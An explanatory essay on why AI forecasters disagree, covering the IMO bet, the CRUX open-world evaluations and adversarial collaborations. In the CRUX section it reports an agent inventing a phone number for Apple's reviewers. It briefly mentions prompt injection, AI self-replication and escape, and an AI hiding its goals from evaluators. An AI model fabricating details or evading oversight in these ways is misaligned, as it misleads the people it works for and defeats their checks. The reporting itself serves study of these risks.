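In the autumn of 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky held long online discussions with two other researchers who worried about AI, Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. He and Ngo talked mainly about how hard alignment would be, while he and Christiano argued mostly about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected progress to be very fast but fairly smooth, so that AI would have enormous economic effects before it could take over. Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt jump, possibly with little economic effect beforehand.

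Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a prediction they disagreed on. Yudkowsky listed events that seemed more likely if Christiano was right, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much either, and thought spending on that scale would come only after humanity had faced the danger from AI. He was willing to bet on very fast economic growth before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was ending. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, wrote that they had also looked for events Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days."

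They did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano treated as 16%. Since this made a gold twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, Christiano counted a gold as one "bit" of credit for Yudkowsky, meaning that someone who had trusted both men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold. If no AI won gold, the result would favor Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano stopped recommending this rule when a commenter objected that neither man had put much effort into the question.

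He also wrote that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%. If AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would raise them by less.

Systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), they solved the same five of the six problems, and the one they missed was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano had said he would change his view less in almost exactly this case.

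Even this simple wager needed a ruling. Traders on the prediction market Manifold argued over whether a new model could settle it by taking the 2024 exam after the questions were public. Christiano ruled that by then only the 2025 contest could count. According to a comment under his original post, he later confirmed that the answer was "yes." It is unclear whether he also raised his forecasts as he had promised. Another commenter had "lost track" of which underlying views had caused the disagreement.

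Epoch AI thought the gold medal was little evidence of progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. That is a fair comparison with AI in early 2025, but the wager tested expectations from 2021 and 2022, and most of the surprising progress had come before the contest.

The result also counted against both men's forecasts. On the scale Christiano used, a forecaster loses 2.6 bits if they gave the event a 16% chance and 3.6 bits if they gave it 8%, so most of the error was common to both. Christiano had also warned that the wager mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He didn't think it had much bearing on whether AI progress is smooth in areas where many people already work, which was closer to what they had been arguing about.

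### What would change Narayanan's mind?

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior advisor at Open Philanthropy, had joined one of the 2021 discussions. In April 2025, she and Narayanan had a public conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, in the magazine that later published the joint statement. They disagreed about whether AI has to learn each job by practicing it in the real world.

Narayanan thought it usually would, so AI's effects would arrive gradually. Cotra thought that skills learned from games, code and simulations might transfer to messier work. She thought AI was unreliable largely because it was still bad at noticing its own errors and learning from a few examples. Once it could do both as well as people, many of its other problems might disappear together. She worried that companies would aim directly for such a system and put little effort into ordinary products. The public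 would then see modest effects for years, followed by very large ones.

She kept asking Narayanan what would change his mind, and he gave unusually concrete answers. Each of these would have moved him a good deal:

- a general personal assistant, arriving in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights without special setup and that he would want to use
- an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell
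- AI learning any real-world skill mostly in a lab, such as driving, or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client
- records from inside AI companies showing that staff were letting AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money

The assistant would matter to him because it had arrived so quickly. When GPT-4 came out, he said, everyone expected such agents within a week. Developers then ran into about half a dozen barriers, including unreliability, cost and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI in a web page or email. If developers overcame all of these within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how.

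The two years are nearly over, and Narayanan doesn't seem to think that this has happened. In his July 2026 keynote he still presented unreliability as a major barrier. But he and Cotra never agreed on who would decide. The wording "well enough that you'd want to use it" leaves the decision to Narayanan, which is reasonable for a question about his own beliefs but would not persuade anyone who suspects he is hard to please. If a good assistant arrived in 2028, the result would be even harder to interpret, because he could say that the barriers had taken several years to overcome, as he expected.

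The questions also went mostly one way. Narayanan asked Cotra why she expected AI's abilities to become less uneven, but not what would make her less worried. She did say she would be reassured if AI needed huge amounts of data for each new job, because problems would then appear first in smaller forms. She didn't say how much evidence of this would be enough.

Cotra and Narayanan got further on policy than the joint statement later did. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine a randomized trial showing that AI could talk ordinary high school students through making smallpox. He said he would rather respond by screening the materials needed to make it, and thought pausing AI development was one of the least effective measures. But he accepted that "some version of a pause" could be warranted if the evidence was strong enough and a pause would keep the ability from attackers. A pause wouldn't do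 that if models that anyone could download were about as good as the best ones.

Narayanan also said that people should assume every model will be able to escape and copy itself, and that safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult. He meant this partly as a precaution, but it suggests that he would react quite differently from FRI's participants to the finding about self-replication that did most to bring their typical pairs closer to agreement. If evaluators announced that AI could do this, he might say that good defenses should already have allowed for it.

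### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on forecasts

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, and Kokotajlo had disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill to regulate advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. When they talked privately, they found that they agreed about much else. In October they published a joint proposal, TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Governments could require its four measures, or companies could adopt them voluntarily:

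- When a company first observes a major new capability, it tells the public that the capability exists, but not how it was achieved. A government institute could pass on the news without naming the company.
- Each company publishes the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- Each company publishes its safety case, which explains why it believes its models won't cause a catastrophe. It can remove sensitive parts, and regulators don't have to approve the document.
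- The law protects employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks, with the protections in SB 1047 as a starting point.

Ball and Kokotajlo did not make a joint forecast. They said they shared "deep uncertainty" about where AI was heading, and described opinions ranging from AI being something like the invention of word processing to it being a new species smarter than humans. They didn't say where on this range either of them stood, and didn't need to, because people with either view could support disclosure. They argued that it will prevent needless laws, a reason for those who expect AI to be modest, and that a company might otherwise build superintelligence in secret, a reason for those who expect superintelligence.

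The proposal was more specific than the joint statement that Kokotajlo signed 13 months later, though the two overlap heavily. Under the proposal, a company's own safety plan would define what counts as a major capability, so a company that wanted to disclose less could write a less demanding plan. The joint statement's general wording avoids this weakness.

Kokotajlo has reached similar agreements with two quite different sets of opponents, which suggests that transparency is easy to agree on. The conversations may not have been needed to discover this. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* counts Ball and Kokotajlo, along with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, as part of "a growing coalition" of experts who want more transparency. Ball and Kokotajlo also did not change their minds about the bill, writing that they "disagree still" about its merits.

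### Is CRUX the promised set of metrics?

In the joint statement, the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams said they were working on ways to measure which of their two futures was coming true. A few months later, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). CRUX is a separate project, although its name could be taken to refer to the metrics the two teams promised.

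Kapoor and Narayanan conceived it and belong to the five-person core team. The other 12 authors come from universities, companies, nonprofits and government. They include Helen Toner, who co-wrote CSET's report on the July 2025 workshop, and two researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute. Kapoor and colleagues say the members have a range of expectations about AI's future, but none of them wrote *AI 2027*. They thank Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt for conversations that informed the project. They also thank Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the two teams together for the joint statement, for comments on the first experiment.

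CRUX runs what its members call open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an AI agent one long, messy task in the real world, help it past incidental obstacles, and then read the record of what it did. An ordinary benchmark has many short tasks that a computer can grade. Kapoor and colleagues think such benchmarks can overstate AI's abilities, because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on. Benchmarks can also understate those abilities. An agent may fail a shopping test because it was stopped by a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and that failure is weak evidence that it couldn't have done the shopping.

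Open-world evaluations have a sample of one, so luck can matter more than the difference between two models. Nobody can repeat the test exactly because the internet keeps changing. When people step in to help, it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed to the success. These evaluations are therefore better at showing that AI can do something than at showing how often it will.

For the first experiment, the team told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model operate a computer. The researchers were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, which included a privacy policy, security certificates and several of Apple's forms.

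The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple took ten days to approve it. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without anyone suggesting it, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

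It made two notable errors. It forgot where to find login details that the team had already given it, and a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, which the team didn't notice until later. People stepped in four other times because Apple's rules or faults in the setup required it. The finished app worked, except for a sound switch that did nothing.

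Both camps could claim this result. Those who expect rapid automation can point out that an AI did nearly all of a bureaucratic task for the price of a meal, while those who expect slow adoption can point to the phone number, since few businesses would want an employee who makes up contact details when convenient. Nobody had published a prediction that either outcome would have contradicted.

### Can agents do open-ended AI research?

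CRUX's next major experiment was about automated AI research, which is much closer to the center of the dispute. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could answer the kind of question that researchers spend months on.

They called their method a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers or have learned them in training. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

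One question was whether researchers can measure and control an AI model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and additional credit for computing power. The six days included a one-day extension, which the researchers granted so that the agents could carry out improvements they had said they would make with more time.

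The graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first ideas reasonable, even similar to the graders' own early approaches. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and writing code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make the papers more impressive.

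By reading the agents' logs, the researchers identified five recurring failures:

- **Poor judgment.** The agents rejected promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as important findings.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
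- **Failure to start over.** The agents often made small corrections, but neither abandoned its overall approach, even though its own reviewer never once recommended acceptance.
- **Poor use of resources.** One agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.
- **Forgotten instructions.** Both papers went over the nine-page limit, which alone would have led the conference to reject them.

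The software around the model could have caused some of this, so the team repeated one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It found a more realistic dataset, but its paper had most of the same faults.

The study's sample was only two papers, and its graders were coauthors of the study who knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. The original researchers also had far more time and computing power than the agents. The team argues that more of either would not have helped much, because the agents didn't use all they had and the graders objected mainly to the agents' choices. This is plausible for these agents, but a better-designed system might have used the extra time well.

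The results are also somewhat old. Anthropic had restricted the AI research abilities of its Fable 5 model, so even in July the team couldn't test the company's strongest system, and companies have released better models since. The experiments show that two mid-2026 systems had poor research judgment, but not how long this will last.

The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for thinking it unlikely that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and that this could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the logs. Choosing different papers might have produced different results, and a reader looking for failures of creativity may find more of them in thousands of lines of logs. To reduce the risk of bias, the team recruited coauthors with other views and released reviews, survey answers and logs, though it withheld the detailed logs for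 the paper that wasn't yet public. The coauthors still disagree about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents settled on an early belief and couldn't reason their way out of it.

### Did the two camps predict different results?

Like FRI's cruxes, these experiments can favor one camp only if the camps expected different results. Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues collected predictions from 12 people who work on AI research, evaluation or policy. These people knew how the agents would work but not which questions they would get.

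| Prediction | Answer before the experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The paper earns at least a "weak accept" | 30% (median) | Neither did |
| The agent produces something of interest to the original authors | 60% (median) | Both did, in minor findings |
| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't | 10 of 12 expected it | It did |
| The agent gets stuck in errors it can't fix | 9 of 11 expected it | It fixed all but one |
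| The agent cherry-picks or manipulates its results | 7 of 11 expected it | No significant evidence of it |

The forecasters were about right on the overall outcome but too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty. Their answers varied a lot, and they had little confidence in them. But none of the 12 was from the AI 2027 team, and the published summary doesn't separate people who expect an intelligence explosion from people who don't, so the result can't be counted against either camp.

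Kokotajlo's team might well have predicted the same failures. Like OpenBrain's superhuman coder in *AI 2027*, the agents could do the engineering but had poor research judgment. The result also fits the view that judgment will remain a bottleneck for a long time.

A rejection might prove little. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that Kokotajlo's team had given each paper a 35% chance of acceptance, and Narayanan and Kapoor had given it 15%. The chance of rejection would then have been 65% according to Kokotajlo's team and 85% according to Narayanan and Kapoor, so a rejection would have favored Narayanan and Kapoor by only about 1.3 to 1. An acceptance would have favored Kokotajlo's team by about 2.3 to 1. Either result would have been useful, but neither would have come close to settling the argument.

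The camps might also disagree about whether the test matters. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. Much of it involves improving things a computer can measure, such as how fast a model runs, and agents are already good at that. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they expect this to speed up narrow kinds of progress but not to cause an explosion, citing Amdahl's law. If AI does half of the work 100 times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project is only about twice as fast. But the project becomes about nine times as fast if AI can speed up 90% of the work, and about 50 times as fast at 99%.

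Kapoor and Narayanan add that even if agents overcome their current weaknesses, further bottlenecks may appear, including some that nobody has recognized yet. That may be true, since researchers have often discovered one obstacle only after solving another. But it makes Kapoor and Narayanan's position harder to test. If an agent's paper earns a clear acceptance next year, they could say without contradicting themselves that another bottleneck remains, unless they commit beforehand to what an acceptance would mean.

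The team plans to repeat the evaluations with newer models and more papers, which would show how quickly research judgment improves. The two camps probably do expect different answers to that question. Kapoor and Narayanan have also said they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future. Such a collaborator could help choose the papers and interpret the logs, and could record the other camp's predictions before the agents start work.

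## Why did so much discussion change so few minds?

Adding an opponent to the CRUX team could make its experiments fairer, but earlier exchanges give little reason to expect anyone to change sides. After weeks of discussion in FRI's 2023 collaboration, most participants could state the other side's arguments, yet the typical skeptic still ended at 0.12% and the typical concerned participant at 20%. Stubbornness may be part of the explanation, but perfectly open-minded people who began where these participants did would also have moved very little.

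### Why a confident skeptic should expect to stay put

A person's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% therefore can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise it to at least 1%.

If *a* is the chance she gives to such news, those cases contribute at least *a* × 1% to the average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So:

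*a* × 1% ≤ 0.1%, and therefore *a* ≤ 10%

In general, the chance that a forecast will grow *k*-fold is at most 1/*k*. This limit applies to the whole period to 2100 as well as to any single piece of news. Suppose she writes down her forecast the first time it reaches 1%, or in 2100 if it never does. Today's forecast of 0.1% must equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts she might write down, so the same calculation applies.

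Even an open-minded person can expect that her estimate of an unlikely event will probably never rise. Someone with ticket 472 in a raffle whose organizers draw the three digits one at a time starts with a 0.1% chance of winning. The first digit has a 10% chance of matching, which would raise her chance to 1%, and a 90% chance of not matching, which would reduce it to zero. She will believe whatever the draw shows, but she expects a 90% chance that she will never see her odds improve.

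The limit explains why Rosenberg and colleagues found so few questions that skeptics expected to change their minds, but it explains less about the concerned group. Someone who put the risk at 25% could consistently see a 50% chance of dropping to 5% if she also saw a 50% chance of rising to 45%. The concerned participants expected no change that large by 2030, perhaps because things could still go wrong in the 70 years after that. The limit also applies only to what skeptics *expect*. If the concerned group is right about AI, skeptics will meet alarming news more often than they predict.

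Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find one question whose answer would greatly reduce the disagreement, since otherwise they would already disagree less. One of their own examples shows that this is too strong. They imagine one person who puts extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI set off explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1% if it didn't. The first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Each person's forecasts are consistent, and the answer would end nearly all of their disagreement. Unlike this pair, FRI's participants disagreed about what goals AI would have and how governments would react as well as how fast AI would progress, so no single event by 2030 could settle most of their disagreement.

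### Can rational people agree to disagree?

Two people can agree on what every piece of evidence means and still make very different forecasts. Suppose a skeptic forecasts a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe (odds of 1 to 999) and a concerned person forecasts 25% (odds of 1 to 3). They then see an event that both consider ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by ten, which takes the skeptic to 10 to 999, or about 1%, and the concerned person to 10 to 3, or about 77%. The concerned person's odds are still 333 times the skeptic's, and the gap between their forecasts has grown from 25 percentage points to 76.

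A famous theorem seems to suggest the opposite. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, people must end up with the same probabilities and so cannot agree to disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a philosophy paper about group decisions, gives the conditions. The people must update their beliefs rationally, have started from identical probabilities, and have common knowledge of one another's current probabilities and rationality. Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things, knows that the others know them, and so on without end.

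Suppose two geologists both start at 50% on whether a valley contains oil. One runs a test whose result is three times as likely if there is oil, and announces 75%. The other runs a different test, gets a result three times as likely if there is none, and announces 25%. Each knows where the other started and trusts the other's arithmetic, so each can work out the other's test result from the announced number alone. If the tests are independent, the two results cancel out and both geologists return to 50% without having to argue.

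FRI recruited its participants because they disagreed, so they did not start with the same probabilities. They also did not trust each other's reasoning enough to treat a forecast as evidence. A skeptic who sees a colleague forecast 25% can conclude either that the colleague knows something or that the colleague reasons badly about this subject. A few skeptics did raise their forecasts slightly after learning how worried other people were. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* raises similar doubts about applying the theorem to real disputes, especially about its assumption that people start with identical probabilities.

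The geologists also had private test results to share, which the forecasters mostly lacked. By the end of the project, both groups of forecasters had seen much of the same material, and Rosenberg and colleagues think that calls and online comments gave them little new evidence about what AI will do. Discussion works much better when people have different facts than when they weigh the same facts differently.

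### The same safeguards, counted two ways

Teshi, a concerned participant, described two habits of reasoning that could produce very different starting points. Skeptics tend to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, which Teshi called "default-success." Teshi and many others in the concerned group list what must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those probabilities, which is "default-failure." Multiplying makes both results small, so the first method gives a low chance of extinction and the second gives a low chance of survival.

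To see how much this matters, suppose that four safeguards stand between humanity and a dangerous AI. Developers might learn to align it, companies might use what the developers learned, evaluators might catch the systems that go wrong, and governments might shut those systems down. Give each safeguard an invented 80% chance of working:

| How the safeguards combine | Calculation | Chance of extinction |
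|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough to save humanity | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.16% |
| Humanity needs all four | 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) | 59% |
| All four work together or fail together | 0.2 | 20% |

Two people could agree about every safeguard and still get answers that differ 369-fold. The answers also depend on how many safeguards a person lists. Eight such safeguards would give about 0.0003% by the first method and 83% by the second.

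The first two rows assume that the safeguards fail independently, which is doubtful. An AI clever enough to hide its goals from its developers might well hide them from evaluators too. When failures tend to go together like this, multiplying the separate probabilities makes the skeptics' answer too low and the concerned group's too high. Each side should instead ask how likely the next safeguard is to fail *given* that the earlier ones already have. (It is a coincidence that the last row matches the concerned group's final median.)

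Whether one safeguard can make up for another's failure depends on how AI develops. Stella, a concerned participant, thought one of the skeptics' best arguments was that gradual progress would produce many AI systems with different interests. Even a superintelligent AI might then fail to hack into military computers, because other systems nearly as capable would try to stop it. In such a world, safeguards could back each other up. Teshi expected people to lose control by default to an AI much more capable than they are, and its aims would then shape the planet as human aims do now. In that case, people would have to get nearly everything right before such an AI existed.

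### What counts as good evidence?

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, will die out this century, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that people will go on living safely alongside AI much smarter than they are.

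Each view has historical support. Humanity has survived for at least 2,000 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a 1 in 2,002 (0.05%) chance of extinction in the next century. That is not far from the median skeptic's forecast, but none of those centuries had machines smarter than humans. The concerned group pointed instead to the arrival of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents.

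Wesley, from the concerned group, argued that when comparisons give such different answers, people should at least doubt extremely confident starting points. For example, someone who gives 95% weight to the 0.05% estimate and 5% to a comparison that implies a 30% risk should forecast about 1.5%. A skeptic could reply that anybody can raise a forecast this way by proposing a frightening enough comparison. Blake, for one, mentioned Y2K, the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. Wesley's argument therefore counts heavily against a forecast of one in a billion, but much less against one of 1%.

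The groups also disagreed about how much to trust theory. Blake said that "reality usually overwhelms theory," and suspected that this would happen to detailed accounts of AI catastrophe. Gus distrusted thought experiments after spending time on them at college. Stella understood the objection. She wrote that many arguments for extinction rely on long chains of reasoning about vague concepts such as "intelligence," with no direct evidence, and that arguments of this type are often wrong. Wesley denied that the basic case was long or convoluted: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

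Wesley's short version doesn't address whether such a system would have any such goal, or whether people would stop it first. The skeptics' standard also has a weakness. They would change their minds after seeing dangerous behavior in real systems, which is sensible only if the first serious incidents are survivable. Where evidence was lacking, the two groups relied on different ways of reasoning, though Rosenberg and colleagues note that both knew their own could fail.

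Some of the gap may come from people answering slightly different questions. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die on which you know that one side has a star and that three others might. You could reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, because you know of only one star, and 4/6 if asked whether a star *could* come up. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance of this kind, not from randomness, and recommends reporting both figures. A skeptic who counts only what the evidence supports and a worried researcher who counts whatever it doesn't rule out could disagree less than it appears from their single numbers. Nobody has tested whether FRI's participants were doing this.

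### Trust, loyalty and motive

Each group expected to learn most from seeing its own peers change their minds. This needn't be tribalism, since participants probably trusted those peers to do so only for good reasons. But such trust can keep a disagreement going indefinitely, because we judge how well people reason partly by whether their conclusions seem sensible. A skeptic who hears someone forecast a 50% risk may trust that person less rather than worry more.

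Kahneman argued in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, that people believe the reasons for a conclusion because they already believe the conclusion, and that in politics and religion the conclusion comes mainly from people they love and trust. He cited experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross in which people tried to pick out genuine suicide notes and some were told they had done well. Those people came to think of themselves as more empathetic, and they still did after the experimenters explained that the feedback had been a mix-up.

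Scientists' existing beliefs can also affect how they judge their own and their peers' research, according to studies listed in slides by the psychologist Cory Clark, which the American Society for Nutrition (2022) published. Kahneman offered himself as an example. He publicly retracted a chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* after other researchers failed to reproduce many of the findings in it, but could not name one important opinion he had changed as a result.

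Group loyalty could have discouraged people on both sides from changing their minds. A safety researcher who decided that the risk was negligible would have to question their career, and a superforecaster who became alarmed might lose standing among other forecasters. But FRI's data suggest that loyalty isn't the whole explanation. Members of the same group often disagreed about whether a given event would be good or bad news, which people repeating a party line would be unlikely to do. Some concerned participants also cut their forecasts substantially when governments began to pay attention. Loyalty could still have influenced people's overall risk forecasts, with each person finding their own reasons for an answer their friends would accept.

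Personality is another possible explanation. The skeptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered more email, so Rosenberg and colleagues wonder whether they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. This evidence is weak because FRI gave nobody a personality test, and the concerned participants may just have had busier jobs. Researchers could test for group loyalty by attributing the same argument to either a skeptic or a safety researcher and seeing whether people's ratings changed. FRI didn't do this, so motivated reasoning remains a plausible explanation, but we don't know how much it mattered.

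### Do opponents in other sciences change their minds?

If AI risk were unusually resistant to discussion, adversarial collaborations on other subjects should have changed more minds. The 2001 project on the feminist bank teller had a major advantage over FRI's because the researchers could run experiments. Hertwig thought some people had misread "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group. He proposed two clearer phrases, "bank tellers *and are*" and "bank tellers *who are*" feminists, and predicted the error would disappear with both. Kahneman agreed about "who are" but expected the error to persist with "and are."

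Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked separate groups of students how many of 100 women like the one described would fit each phrase. An average above the one for plain "bank tellers" meant the students were making the conjunction error. In the first experiment, each student also estimated the number of high school teachers. Hertwig then proposed a second experiment without this category, and Kahneman proposed a third with five extra categories, which students had to rank before giving their estimates.

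| Average estimate out of 100 | One extra category | None | Five, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | Not tested |

In the first experiment, the error appeared with all three phrases, so Hertwig and Kahneman were both wrong about "who are." A second story in that experiment, about a man named James, produced no error. In Hertwig's experiment, the error disappeared with both of his phrases, as he had predicted. In Kahneman's, it came back with "and are." Each man found conditions that favored his own theory, and they still disagreed when the project ended.

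They did learn that the extra categories mattered, which neither had predicted. But the question about wording stayed open for another 20 years. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a 2021 replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, found the error again in the bank teller story and no support for the idea that ambiguous wording caused it. The James story again produced no error. FORRT's catalog of replications records the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

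A much larger test, published in *Nature* in 2025, compared two theories of consciousness. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another, expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronized for as long as a person saw an image. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, expected a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the image disappeared. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people using three methods. They did not find the lasting synchronization, and mostly did not find the burst. Some other predictions succeeded, so neither theory was a clear winner. Lucia Melloni, one of the project's leaders, says in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How adversarial collaboration makes better science better scientists* that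 the theories' supporters don't need to change their minds, and that such a change is "not even wanted," because science is a process.

Kahneman concluded that "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters." He had first seen this about 40 years earlier, when he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about a visual effect. He would design an experiment, and she would agree in advance that a certain result would contradict her theory. When the result came in as he had predicted, she would find a good explanation within minutes of why it fitted her theory. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory, and he called this the "15 IQ point benefit."

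He thought people did this honestly. Before an experiment, it is hard to see how your theory could produce a result that it seems to rule out, so you concede that the result would count against you. Once you know the result, you can work backward from it to find an explanation much more easily. The same could happen with FRI's cruxes. A skeptic who said in 2023 that a finding of dangerous capabilities would multiply their forecast by ten may sincerely conclude, after such a finding, that it means something else.

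*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of former participants that is a little more encouraging. One scholar had definitely changed their mind after learning that their team's choice of analysis had caused part of the conflict. But none of the 29 said the results favored the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. Motivated reasoning would explain this pattern, but so would scholars being more willing to answer a survey about a project that went well for them. An arbiter who had overseen several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not justified such a complete change, because both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand.

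Defenders of the method therefore judge it by other standards. Mellers and colleagues wanted surprising results, insightful discussion and new hypotheses to test. Kahneman valued it as an alternative to "angry science," in which critics attack a caricature of the weakest argument. His opponents all ended on friendlier terms with him than they had started. In the survey, 27 of the 29 scholars said they would take part in another such project, nine of them only in the right circumstances, and nobody thought the work was worse than their usual research. This sample favors the method, since all of the scholars had finished or nearly finished a project.

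FRI's collaboration does fairly well by these standards. It showed that near-term economic growth was a poor test of who was right, and that the skeptics were quite worried about later centuries. Outsiders can now argue with what each side believes. But the defense is weaker for AI than for psychology. Psychologists could wait 20 years for someone to repeat the bank teller study, while governments have to decide what to do about AI before the forecasters agree.

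More time might help. Kahneman's most satisfying collaboration was with Gary Klein, who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. They worked together for six or seven years, despite objections from colleagues on both sides, and agreed on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. FRI gave 22 people eight weeks, and Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether a smaller group who worked well together and met in person would get further. Kahneman and Klein became close friends and published their paper as "A Failure to Disagree," but Kahneman said their basic beliefs had stayed different. Klein still enjoyed stories about bureaucratic rules causing stupid mistakes, while Kahneman still preferred stories about smug experts being wrong.
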